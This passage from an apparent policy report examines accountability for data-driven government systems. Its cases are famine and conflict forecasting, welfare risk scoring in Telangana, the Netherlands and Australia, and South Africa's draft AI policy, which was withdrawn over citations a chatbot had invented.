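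For IPC's *Major food and nutrition crisis persists as conflict enters fourth year* (2026), 25 experts worked remotely on 195 areas. They carried over the previous classification for 79 and could make projections for only 56. They found no area in famine, largely because starving people had moved elsewhere. In October a new alert described two camps in South Darfur where 38% and 30.8% of children were acutely malnourished. UN News' *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* reports that the committee still had too little survey data for a full analysis. allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026) reports that in late November WFP, the UN's food agency, still considered the risk of famine a major concern.

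Whoever obstructs a survey therefore benefits from the missing data. An area that nobody can reach does not appear on the map as a famine, and a government can cite the map to deny one. Classifying a famine on "reasonable evidence" reduces this problem but still requires clear evidence on two of the three thresholds.

### Estimates that need no permission

WFP's HungerMap is a public website that shows how many people in each region are eating too little. Its figures don't need a committee's agreement. They come from recent surveys where those exist and from machine-learning estimates elsewhere. *Machine learning can guide food security efforts when primary data are not available* (Martini et al., 2022) describes the method. The models learn from past household surveys how food consumption varies with conditions such as rainfall, vegetation, food prices and deaths in conflict. At best, they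 explained 81% of the variation in insufficient food consumption.

A ministry cannot delay such an estimate by missing a meeting. But the models estimate diet, and a famine finding also requires evidence of malnutrition and deaths. The models are probably least reliable in besieged towns, because surveyors rarely reach them and so collect little training data there. WFP is also less independent of the government than its model is, because it needs the government's permission to deliver food.

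Whether this strengthens accountability depends on who has to respond. Because Sudan chaired the working group, it had to accept or refuse the MSF survey. Its refusal is on record, with reasons that the review committee could examine and reject. A government can ignore a HungerMap estimate without giving any reason, because a website is not a forum in Bovens's sense. If donors replaced the working groups with machine estimates, they would know more about hunger, but governments would have to explain their decisions less often.

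The satellite images of Zamzam's graveyards suggest a better use for machine estimates. Like those estimates, the images needed no permission, and they mattered because they went to a committee that had to publish a conclusion. A rule could likewise require the IPC to open a review when a machine estimate is alarming, and to invite the government to reply by a fixed date. The committee would go ahead if no reply came.

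### Forecasting violence

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes forecasts of armed conflict every month. *ViEWS: A political violence early-warning system* (Hegre et al., 2019) describes the original version, which covered Africa. That version combined the results of many models, whose inputs included each place's history of violence, population, economy, political institutions and terrain, as well as conflicts in neighbouring places. It gave the probability of violence in each country, and in each grid square about 55 kilometres wide, for each of the next 36 months. Later versions predict the number of deaths.

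ViEWS has also tested other researchers' methods through a competition to predict, in advance, how conflict deaths in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. *United They Stand* (Vesco and colleagues, 2022) reports that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry.

Accuracy scores for conflict forecasts can mislead. Most wars in any month were already under way the month before, so a forecaster who predicts no change will be right about nearly every country but miss each new war. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) examines outbreaks in peaceful countries, which are so rare that a model has few examples to learn from. Governments would benefit most from a warning in these cases.

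ViEWS publishes its forecasts online, so a foreign ministry, a journalist and a rebel commander can all read the same forecast, but none of them has a duty to respond. *Seeing Is Predicting* (Iazzolino, McGeer and Stremlau, 2022), an account of an Oxford workshop on acting early in conflicts, observes that most policymakers are cautious about basing decisions on such predictions and that people far from the conflict usually design the models.

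An official who does act may be unable to explain the forecast. In United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala argues that people cannot challenge, audit or take responsibility for a prediction they cannot question. He wants complex models paired with simpler ones whose rules people can read, so that a diplomat who hears that war is 70% likely also learns why and where the evidence is weakest. This would help a forum question the official, but he offers no evidence that the simpler models forecast conflict as accurately as the complex ones. The maize setting in Malawi's drought model also showed that readable rules are not enough.

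### General-purpose AI in forecasting tournaments

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now forecast almost any event described to them. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, asks models and people the same questions about future events and scores the probabilities they give. It mainly uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. Models have advanced a lot since GPT-4.5, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed.

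In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a public tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of its human competitors.

These results may not carry over to a district in Darfur. Organisers choose questions they can later settle from public sources, and most of these concern well-reported events. A model that relies on news reports will have much less information about a place journalists cannot reach, and nobody can score its forecast there without a count of the dead.

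Marwala writes that AI already shapes how governments assess threats, but he names no government, and documented cases of officials acting on a chatbot's forecast are scarce. Informal use is easy to imagine, since an adviser in a poor ministry can get a probability of a coup in a neighbouring country in seconds at almost no cost. Unless the adviser saves the answer, a later inquiry will find no record of it. Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the New Shape of Democratic Power and Peace Processes*, warn that AI can weaken accountability, most acutely in fragile states. They recommend using AI to assist political judgement, not replace it.

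### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a typhoon forecast, a forecast of violence can change the event it predicts, because the people who might cause or prevent the violence can act on it.

Suppose ten districts each have a 60% chance of serious violence this year if nobody intervenes, and a forecaster correctly estimates that risk. The government sends mediators to all ten, at 1.5 million per district, and they cut the risk in each to 20%. Each outbreak would cost 5 million. On average, two districts see violence instead of six, so the government spends 15 million and avoids 20 million in losses.

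An auditor who compares the forecasts with the outcomes will conclude that the forecaster overstated the risk threefold. A rival who had said 20% would look well calibrated. The official will also look wasteful, because at a 20% risk the expected loss was 1 million per district, less than the mediators cost. If the government takes the auditor's advice and stops paying for mediation, it can expect six outbreaks the next year.

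Pre-emptive force can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the true risk in ten other districts is 20%, but the forecast is 60%. The government sends soldiers, whose arrests and shootings provoke an armed response and raise the risk to 60%.

| | Mediators | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody acts | 60% | 20% |
| Forecast | 60% | 60% |
| Risk after the government acts | 20% | 60% |
| Expected outbreaks in ten districts | 2 instead of 6 | 6 instead of 2 |
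| Apparent quality of the forecast | Three times too high | Perfectly calibrated |
| Apparent quality of the decision | Wasteful | Far-sighted |

Participants in the Oxford workshop worried that acting on a conflict forecast could fuel the conflict. If it did, the scores would reward a forecaster who was wrong and an official who made matters worse. It is unclear how often this happens, and Iazzolino and colleagues found little research on acting early to prevent violence.

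Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities, one if the government does nothing and another if it carries out a stated plan. The IPC did something similar in Tigray when it said how much aid its projection assumed. But a reviewer can check only one of the two probabilities against what happens, so they would also have to compare districts that had similar forecasts but received different treatment, which is impossible if the government intervenes everywhere.

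Some early actions barely affect the event being forecast. Marie Wagner of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, told the workshop about a model of election violence in Uganda that guided the delivery of medical supplies to high-risk areas. Supplies can save lives without changing the chance of violence, so a reviewer can still score the forecast fairly. Scoring is harder when officials try to prevent the violence, because a calm election could mean either that they succeeded or that the forecast was wrong.

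### Publishing or withholding

As with Google's flood forecasts, publication makes it harder for officials to claim nobody warned them. It also lets outsiders check the work. FEWS NET could challenge the working group over Zamzam partly because MSF had announced its findings instead of leaving them with a committee that would not use them.

Publication can also put people in danger. Representatives of Myanmar's military rulers warned aid workers against releasing data on hunger, and in 2024 the IPC removed its assessment of the country from its website because it feared for researchers' safety. This may have protected them, but it also gave the military what it wanted. Frightened governments may also retaliate by expelling aid agencies, which would harm the people who depend on them. Iazzolino and colleagues point to another risk, that somebody will use the data to target particular groups.

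Publishing forecasts is easier to justify for famine than for conflict. An army besieging a town already knows that the people inside are hungry, so it learns little from a famine map. But an army could use a map of the villages most likely to rebel to choose where to attack first. Forecasters could publish conflict risks for large areas and give local detail only to people who can use it to protect others, although someone would have to decide whom to trust with it.

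Marwala proposes shared data spaces with rules on access, and international auditors with real authority to examine high-risk systems. If forecasters also gave such auditors a dated copy of every restricted forecast, a court or parliament could later establish what the government had been told, but only if the forecasters could also show that the government had received the forecast.

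## Risk scores for welfare claimants in India, the Netherlands and Australia

Flood and famine forecasts cover whole districts, but welfare agencies use related techniques to estimate which individual households are poor and which are cheating. A mistake falls on one family, which usually cannot see how the agency reached its answer. Agencies in the Indian state of Telangana, in the Netherlands and in Australia have wrongly turned away or pursued thousands of people in this way. All three countries have elections, a press and courts that can rule against the government. Telangana's system used machine learning, while Australia's automated simple arithmetic and involved no AI. The Dutch government kept the details of one of its systems secret even from the judges who had to rule on it.

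### How a wrong match costs a family its rice

Indian law entitles about two-thirds of the population to subsidised grain. In Telangana a family needs a food security card, usually called a ration card, to buy it. A family qualifies if it earns less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city, owns no four-wheeled vehicle, and has no member with a regular job or a business such as a shop. Officials used to check these conditions by visiting homes and inspecting documents. From 2016 the state also gave them Samagra Vedika, a system supplied by the company Posidex Technologies and first built for the Hyderabad police.

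Samagra Vedika combines as many as 30 government databases, covering matters such as vehicles, land, electricity and pensions. These databases spell the same person's name in different ways, so the software has to estimate which records belong together, a task called entity resolution. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual steps:

1. The software cleans the records, groups similar ones and discards pairs that plainly do not match, because comparing every record with every other would take too long.
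2. It compares the remaining pairs by name, address and date of birth, and a machine-learning model scores how likely each pair is to be the same person.
3. It gathers the matched records into a single profile.

Samagra Vedika then checks the profile against the eligibility rules and tags the family as ineligible if it finds, for example, a car. The match is only an estimate, but the official receives it as fact. Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the tag but not to accept it, so a busy official had little incentive to look further.

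The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, followed the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow living in a Hyderabad slum. The authorities cancelled her family's card in 2016, held her application for renewal for four years, and rejected it in 2021 on the grounds that the family owned a car. The system had confused her husband, Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. While Syed Ali was dying of cancer, the couple were without the card, which would have let them buy up to 12 kilograms of rice for 12 rupees instead of about 480 rupees in the market.

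Nobody from the government visited the house. With help from ASEEM, a local charity, Bee found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then refused her again, claiming that her family earned too much. The journalists found that this was untrue. In January 2024 she still had no card.

### Counting the cancelled cards

Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 applications without notice. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these, because the state began using it in the food programme only in 2016. In an affidavit quoted by The Caravan, the state linked the cancellations to a clean-up of duplicates after officials added numbers from Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, to the ration database. Nobody has published how many families lost their cards for each reason.

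S. Q. Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court. Telangana's High Court dismissed his petition in March 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended. He took the case to the Supreme Court of India, where *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges told the state's lawyers, "It is not a luxury litigation." The court's order in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) called the High Court's dismissal a "cryptic order" and directed the state to make field checks on every cancelled card. It also told the state's most senior civil servant to explain on oath what checks had been made before the cancellations.

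The order should have moved the burden of proof from the families to the state. But the later figures are for applications from families, which suggests that families still had to come forward. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

The share of cards wrongly cancelled could be lower or higher than 7.5%, which the journalists treated as a minimum. It could be lower because families who applied were probably more likely to be eligible than those who did not. It could be higher because some eligible families must have moved away or given up, and officials may have relied on the same bad matches to reject others. The only firm number is the 15,471 approvals. If the 7.5% rate held for all the applications, about 37,000 families would have been eligible, and if it held for all 1.9 million cards, more than 140,000.

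Winning in court did not quickly get families rice either. In November 2023 the High Court found another Hyderabad woman, Maher Bee, eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones. Her family had also lost out over a car it did not own, and polio had left her husband unable to drive. The state began handing out more than 561,000 new cards in July 2025, South First reported. The Deccan Chronicle reported that they were the first in ten years and that the government had told officials to handle pending applications through field surveys.

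### Asking Telangana for an explanation

The state's information technology department refused to release the system's source code, or even the format of its data, because the company, Posidex, had "rights over" them. Posidex declined the journalists' request for an interview and did not reply to a letter from Amnesty International, which could not get access to the software and had to abandon its audit. Masood says the food department sent him to the technology department, and that the supplier gave him no satisfactory answer when he asked how accurate the system was. The two departments and the company each held part of the explanation, but none of them was obliged to give it to the families. Masood also said that local officials used to be able to tell people what had gone wrong, and "now the officials just don't know".

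Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the technology department, publicly defended the system, saying that home visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, which is a fair criticism. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), he added that the system now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before, and that the journalists had found only one wrongly excluded applicant. The Supreme Court petition listed about ten, and the state itself had approved 15,471 applications.

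The 95% figure is the share of ineligible families that the system catches, so it does not show how many eligible families the system rejects. Suppose 1,000 families apply, 100 of them are ineligible, and the system catches 95 of those. Suppose it also wrongly tags 5% of the 900 eligible families, the upper limit the government has given for linking a car or house to the wrong person. It would then reject 45 eligible families, nearly a third of the 140 it turns away, even though both official figures were accurate.

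Somebody has to decide how similar two records must be to count as a match. A looser standard finds more cars that claimants have hidden, but it also wrongly links claimants to more cars that belong to other people. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the journalists that a government which has paid for such a system must show that it finds enough fraud to be worth the money, and so has a reason to tolerate wrongful exclusions. Posidex advertised the savings on its website. The state that bought the system saved money on every cancelled card, even when the cancellation was a mistake that harmed the family.

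### SyRI and the Hague court

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Municipalities and national agencies could ask to run it on a chosen area, and in practice they chose poorer neighbourhoods. A separate body linked the agencies' files under pseudonyms and applied a risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts, education, benefits and health insurance. When the model flagged somebody, analysts at the social affairs ministry reviewed the result and could issue a risk report to the agencies, marking the person as worth investigating.

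A risk report did not legally establish fraud, so an agency still had to prove its case. But the legislation did not require anyone to tell people that a report about them existed. Someone under investigation would have had trouble learning that a model had prompted it, let alone correcting the data.

Civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court found that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and declared that it had no binding force. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but objected that nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The state had withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. It told the court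 that SyRI only compared data and did not learn on its own, but the judges said they could not check this, and the law would have allowed more advanced methods. They also saw a risk of bias against people with low incomes or a migrant background, because the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

The groups won without having to identify anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which the secrecy would have made nearly impossible. The court required the government to show that its system had adequate safeguards. The government did not appeal. By then the law had been in force for six years, even though the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had warned before it took effect that the law's list of data the system could use covered almost all personal data.

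The larger Dutch scandal, over childcare benefits, was outside the scope of the SyRI judgment. The World Bank says the tax administration's own system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people between 2015 and 2019, a disproportionate number of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs, went bankrupt or divorced. Officials often demanded a full year's benefit back over a small paperwork error, and parents had to prove that they had been entitled to it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule behind these demands until October 2019.

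Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry condemned the system as biased and opaque. His party won the election two months later, and he led the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax administration, and taxpayers ultimately paid the fine.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia bases unemployment and some other benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office holds only annual totals from employers. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing those totals with the earnings people had reported to it, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Where the records differed, the department asked people to explain why, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they did not supply enough evidence, the computer divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and billed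 them for any benefit above what they would have received on that income.

An invented example with simplified rules shows the error. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims a benefit of $700 a fortnight for the next 13. The rules pay the full benefit to anyone earning up to $200 a fortnight and deduct 50 cents for every dollar above that. The person earned nothing while on the benefit and reported this, so they have no debt.

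| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while working | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight while on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $700 | $300 |
| "Overpayment" per fortnight | $0 | $400 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

Averaging earnings gives the right answer only for people whose earnings are steady. The scheme mostly checked people who claimed unemployment benefit in some months and worked in others, the group least likely to have steady earnings. Some of those checked did owe money, but an average could not show which ones.

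Before Robodebt, caseworkers used tax data as a reason to investigate, and would ask an employer for records if the claimant had none. Robodebt left claimants to find the evidence themselves. Someone whose old employer had closed could be telling the truth and be unable to prove it. The independent member of parliament Andrew Wilkie (2026) described pensioners, students and jobseekers "trying to prove their innocence against a system that assumed guilt".

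In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled for several claimants, finding that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It cancelled those debts but kept billing other people, who could not cite his rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The ombudsman investigated the same year and recommended clearer letters and fairer procedures, but did little to examine whether averaging was legal. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

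### Settlements and named officials

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that gave victims A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid. The former judge Catherine Holmes then led a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. In her July 2023 report, she called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, referred people for further investigation. Victims' lawyers used evidence the inquiry had uncovered of what officials knew to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

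Consequences for individuals came more slowly. In September 2024 the public service's own investigators found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024). They included two former heads of the department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. The service can fine or demote serving staff but cannot discipline people who have left, so Campbell and Leon's only penalty was being named.

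The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. It changed its decision after its inspector found that its head, who knew one of the six, had not fully withdrawn from the matter. The commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced in March that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The six had not been officially named until then, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains.

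The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that Mark Withnell, who managed compliance at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled social services department officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission for the scheme. The social services department had raised legal objections in 2014, and Information Age reports that Withnell knew of its advice. The commission found that Serena Wilson, another senior official, had also intentionally misled others. Neither case is an example of a moral crumple zone, because the commission faulted both officials for what they knew and concealed, not for being closest to the failure.

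Neither faces trial. According to the report quoted in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*, their key admissions to the investigators are not admissible in a criminal court, and the rest of the evidence was too weak. An inquiry that can force people to answer can uncover more than a prosecutor, but the law usually stops prosecutors from using those answers. Australia learned a good deal about Robodebt through its inquiry but gave up much of its chance to punish anyone for it.

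The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading. Morrison replied that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. That argument alone would excuse any minister who asked few questions. Dennis Thompson's view of foreseeable faults suggests a stricter test of whether a competent minister would have asked for the legal advice on a plan to bill hundreds of thousands of people. A corruption inquiry examines whether someone was dishonest, so being cleared by one does not show that a minister met this test.

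The Greens complained that Robodebt's "architects" had "walked away scot-free", The Point reported. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argues in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) that people decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible. A better model might have estimated fortnightly income more accurately, but officials could still have withheld the legal advice about it, as they did with Robodebt.

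### Late correction

| System | Who had to prove what | Time before a court or government stepped in | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samagra Vedika, Telangana | Families, that they did not own a car or earn too much | About six years from 2016 to the Supreme Court's order | No reported penalty for any official or the supplier |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Agencies in law, but people might never learn of a report | Six years from the law taking effect | The state lost its legal basis for the system |
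| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | Parents, that they were entitled to the money | Several years; the highest court changed its position in 2019 | Cabinet resigned; regulator fined the tax administration |
| Robodebt, Australia | Claimants, that they had reported their earnings correctly | About four years from 2015 | State repaid and compensated victims; two officials found corrupt, none prosecuted |

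The record gives little support to the claim that strong institutions prevent this kind of harm and weak ones allow it. The Dutch and Australian systems ran for about as long as Telangana's before anyone with power stopped them. Institutions in both rich countries had seen the problem early. In the Netherlands, the Council of State commented on SyRI. In Australia, the social services department objected to averaging and Carney ruled for individual claimants. Both governments carried on anyway.

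These cases are a biased sample, though. A fraud system that a ministry drops after its lawyers object does not become a scandal, and nobody counts such systems. Strong institutions may prevent a good deal of harm that never reaches the news. But the cases show that such institutions cannot be relied on to catch a bad system before it does large-scale harm.

The countries differed more clearly in what happened afterwards. Australia refunded the money, paid compensation twice and named officials, and the Dutch government fell. In Telangana, the remedy was a new card, with no reported payment for the years of missing rice. India's Supreme Court acted firmly, but the administration that had to carry out its order was the one that had cancelled the cards. Voters removed the state's ruling party in 2023, and the new government used the same software to process its own applications.

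### Checking the model first: Bangladesh

A government can also find out how many poor people a system will miss before relying on it. Togo had used phone records to find poor people for payments during the pandemic, which raised hopes that the method could replace costly household surveys. A study in Bangladesh, described by the World Bank, compared the method with the usual approach in a cash programme for the poorest 21% of 106,000 households, which the government ran with the charity GiveDirectly.

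Researchers visited 5,000 households, measured their consumption, and used the results to train two models. One, a proxy-means test, predicted a household's consumption from its assets. The other used more than 1,500 features of its members' phone use. The researchers measured success by recall, the share of poor households that a method selects.

| Method | Recall | Poor households reached, out of about 22,300 |
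|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 21% | about 4,700 |
| Phone records | 32% | about 7,100 |
| Survey of assets | 52% | about 11,600 |

The phone model missed 68% of poor people. The programme had room for only as many households as were poor, so 68% of the money went to people who did not qualify. The researchers could not link 6% of households to any phone records. Poor people often lack a SIM card or change numbers, so these households were probably among those in most need. Only 45% of households thought the phone method was fair.

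Defenders of the phone method point out that it is cheaper than an asset survey, which requires visiting every household. But if the phone data were free and each method's accuracy stayed the same as the number of grants changed, the visits would have to consume nearly 40% of the budget before the phone method reached as many poor households for the same money. The asset survey also performed poorly, missing almost half of the poor. The World Bank concludes that the phone method needs to become more accurate, and notes that it had mixed results in Afghanistan.

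The study matters here because someone paid to establish the facts about 5,000 households at the start. Telangana sent officials to check its system's results against actual households mainly after a court ordered it to, by which time it had cancelled nearly two million cards. Field checks on a random sample of a few thousand tagged families in 2016 would have given a fair estimate of the error rate, and the state would have had to decide openly how many wrongful cancellations it would accept.

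Neighbouring Andhra Pradesh is now testing a "Family Score" that ranks households using about 15 government datasets. The Tribune's *IIT Kanpur's AI solution could help governments identify households needing welfare support* reports that, by its developers' own assessment, the score beat conventional surveys. It can cover about 13.5 million of the state's 17.2 million households, so officials would have to assess the other 3.7 million some other way. One of the developers said that every score comes with a reason, so officials stay in control. But a reason can be wrong, as in Bismillah Bee's case, where it was a car that belonged to somebody else and she had to find the owner herself.

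## Generative AI inside ministries: South Africa and Albania

The welfare systems in Telangana and Australia gave officials a label or a debt to act on. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, can also draft the reasons for a decision. In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national policy on AI because its reference list included academic articles that did not exist. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister and promised that it would award public contracts.

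### How invented sources reached the Government Gazette

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote the draft, borrowing from the European Union's AI Act and from UNESCO and OECD principles. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the drafters wanted people to remain responsible for decisions made with AI support. Cape Argus (2026) reported that they also proposed an AI regulator, an ombudsperson and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when liability is unclear. Such a fund could compensate people for the kind of harm that, in Matthias's view, nobody can justly be blamed for.

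Some officials wrote the draft and others were responsible for quality assurance. The minister, Solly Malatsi, told Daily Maverick (2026) that his office had given robust feedback on the substance from the first draft onwards. But "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", he said, because he assumed that honest officials would not rely on AI without declaring it. The Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March. According to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), by the government news agency SAnews, the draft appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April and the public had two months to respond.

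Each reader could assume that somebody earlier had checked the references. Ministers do not normally look up journal articles, and it would be a poor use of their time. But Dennis Thompson's argument about common faults applies here, because a competent minister in charge of AI policy could have foreseen this lapse in his own department and asked who had checked the sources. A South African court had already warned lawyers in 2023 not to repeat a chatbot's unverified research, according to ITWeb's *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (2026).

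Outsiders found the error within two weeks. Tyronne McCrindle of the organisation Article One had written to Malatsi to ask for a longer comment period. In *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*, McCrindle recounts that he then heard about a fictitious journal in the reference list, looked more closely, and identified six sources that seemed fabricated. iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* reports that a letter from Article One prompted the news outlet News24 to conduct the investigation that made the matter public.

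Some of the journals cited in South Africa's AI policy did not exist. Others were real but had never published the cited articles, according to a cyber-law lecturer in Bizcommunity's *South Africa’s AI policy cited fake research, created by AI*. Daily Maverick gives the example of "Müller Schmidt 2024", supposedly in the European Journal of Law and Technology. The journal is real and Schmidt is a common name among scholars, but the article does not exist. A language model produces text that plausibly fits the request, so it can return a convincing but false citation when asked for European legal scholarship supporting a point. A reader who knows the field may be less suspicious of such a citation than of a careless human error, because the journal is familiar.

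The drafters had used that article to justify sorting AI systems by risk, among other choices. There may be good reasons to sort them this way, and the European Union has published its reasons for doing so. But if a member of parliament had asked Malatsi for South Africa's reasons, part of the written answer would have relied on research that nobody had done.

### Withdrawal and suspensions

Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April, 16 days after publication. He said the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification", and he promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Four days later the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, announced the precautionary suspension of two officials. *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (Moyo, 2026) describes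 them as unnamed. A Sunday newspaper identified two senior officials as the focus of the investigation, but it was unclear whether they were the two suspended.

Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance, which governs in coalition with the African National Congress (ANC). The ANC members of parliament who follow communications policy demanded that he explain himself to the committee that oversees his department, and he wrote to its chair asking to appear. The Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced a hearing for 26 May, at which the department was to explain the withdrawal, its plans for a new policy and any disciplinary action.

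At the hearing, Malatsi admitted that his department had learned of the fake references only after the press reported them, according to iAfrica. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the department said it had traced where the references may have entered the process and was introducing internal controls on AI. The committee was not satisfied with this account, ITWeb reported the next day.

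The hearing fits Bovens's definition of accountability fairly well. The committee could question a named office-holder and pass judgement on him, and he could face consequences. Party rivalry probably made the questions tougher. The ANC attacked Malatsi without mentioning that its own ministers and President Cyril Ramaphosa had also approved the draft. But rivals often have the strongest motive to ask questions, and the public learned more because they did.

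The punishment is harder to assess because a precautionary suspension is only a step in an investigation, and no disciplinary outcome appears to have become public by late November. Malatsi kept his job but bore most of the embarrassment. Business Day wrote in an editorial that a week after the withdrawal, hardly anyone cared which company's chatbot had invented the research. That seems right, since the department would have needed to check the articles whichever chatbot it used, and anyone there could have looked them up.

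Formally withdrawing the draft policy took longer than announcing the withdrawal. The government announced on 5 June that the Cabinet had approved the withdrawal, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and Malatsi's notice appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) quotes the notice, which begins "I, Solly Malatsi". The World Bank cited the withdrawal when it left South Africa off the map of economies with a national AI strategy in its *World Development Report 2026*, as iAfrica's *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (2026) points out.

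### Whether a declaration would have caught the error

In September Malatsi said that relying on AI for research or for writing documents is "only unethical when it's not declared". This standard has some merit. Officials will use chatbots even if the rules forbid it, and a ban would mostly lead them to hide it. A declaration also helps investigators, because signing a false one is a specific fault that they can prove.

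Disclosure alone would not have caught the six invented references, because somebody would still have had to look them up. The best argument for disclosure is that a first-page note saying "prepared with the help of AI" might have prompted someone to do so. Malatsi's explanation supports this, since his office skipped the bibliography on the assumption that nobody had used AI without saying so.

But a reference check works whether or not anyone has declared anything, and it also catches human mistakes. ITWeb reported that the list had 67 entries. At five minutes each, one person could have looked up all of them in under six hours. Even a partial check had a good chance of working, because one false entry would have been reason enough to check the rest. If six of the 67 were false, a checker who looked up ten at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and one who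 looked up 20 would have had about an 89% chance.

A disclosure rule also relies on the person with the strongest motive to break it. The UNESCO-backed research that iAfrica compared with Malatsi's standard found that about 58% of South African content creators used generative AI but only 33% consistently disclosed it. Interviewees feared that disclosure would make their work seem less authentic. Civil servants, unlike content creators, work under codes of conduct, so the figures may not apply to them. But an official whose job depends on expertise may also be reluctant to admit that a chatbot supplied it.

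If every document eventually carries the same sentence about AI, checkers will no longer be able to use it to decide where to look. The cyber-law lecturer asks for more detail, including which tool the department used, who used it and at what stage, and which sections the fake sources affected. A note that a chatbot had compiled the reference list would have been far more useful than a general admission.

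Malatsi's standard also faults officials for the wrong thing. An official who declares the use of AI and then publishes invented research meets the standard but still misleads the public. The standard also makes it unethical to have a chatbot correct some grammar without saying so, though it is hard to see who that harms. Malatsi's own phrase from April, "without proper verification", describes the fault better, and in September he also said that officials should never drop their guard.

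South African courts have judged officials by whether they checked their citations. In 2026 the Labour Court halted a disciplinary hearing against three employees of Matjhabeng municipality because its chairperson had cited legal authorities that the court could not verify. The judge, K. Allen-Yaman, said that the chairperson's ruling could not stand if an AI assistant had generated them. She added that even if the errors were his own, he had not explained the citations when given the chance. In October, *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* (Broughton, 2026) reported that another judge had criticised a commissioner at the state's labour arbitration body for relying on a judgment that did not exist. The court held the commissioner's decision void for a different legal reason, but the judge still thought the commissioner should have checked.

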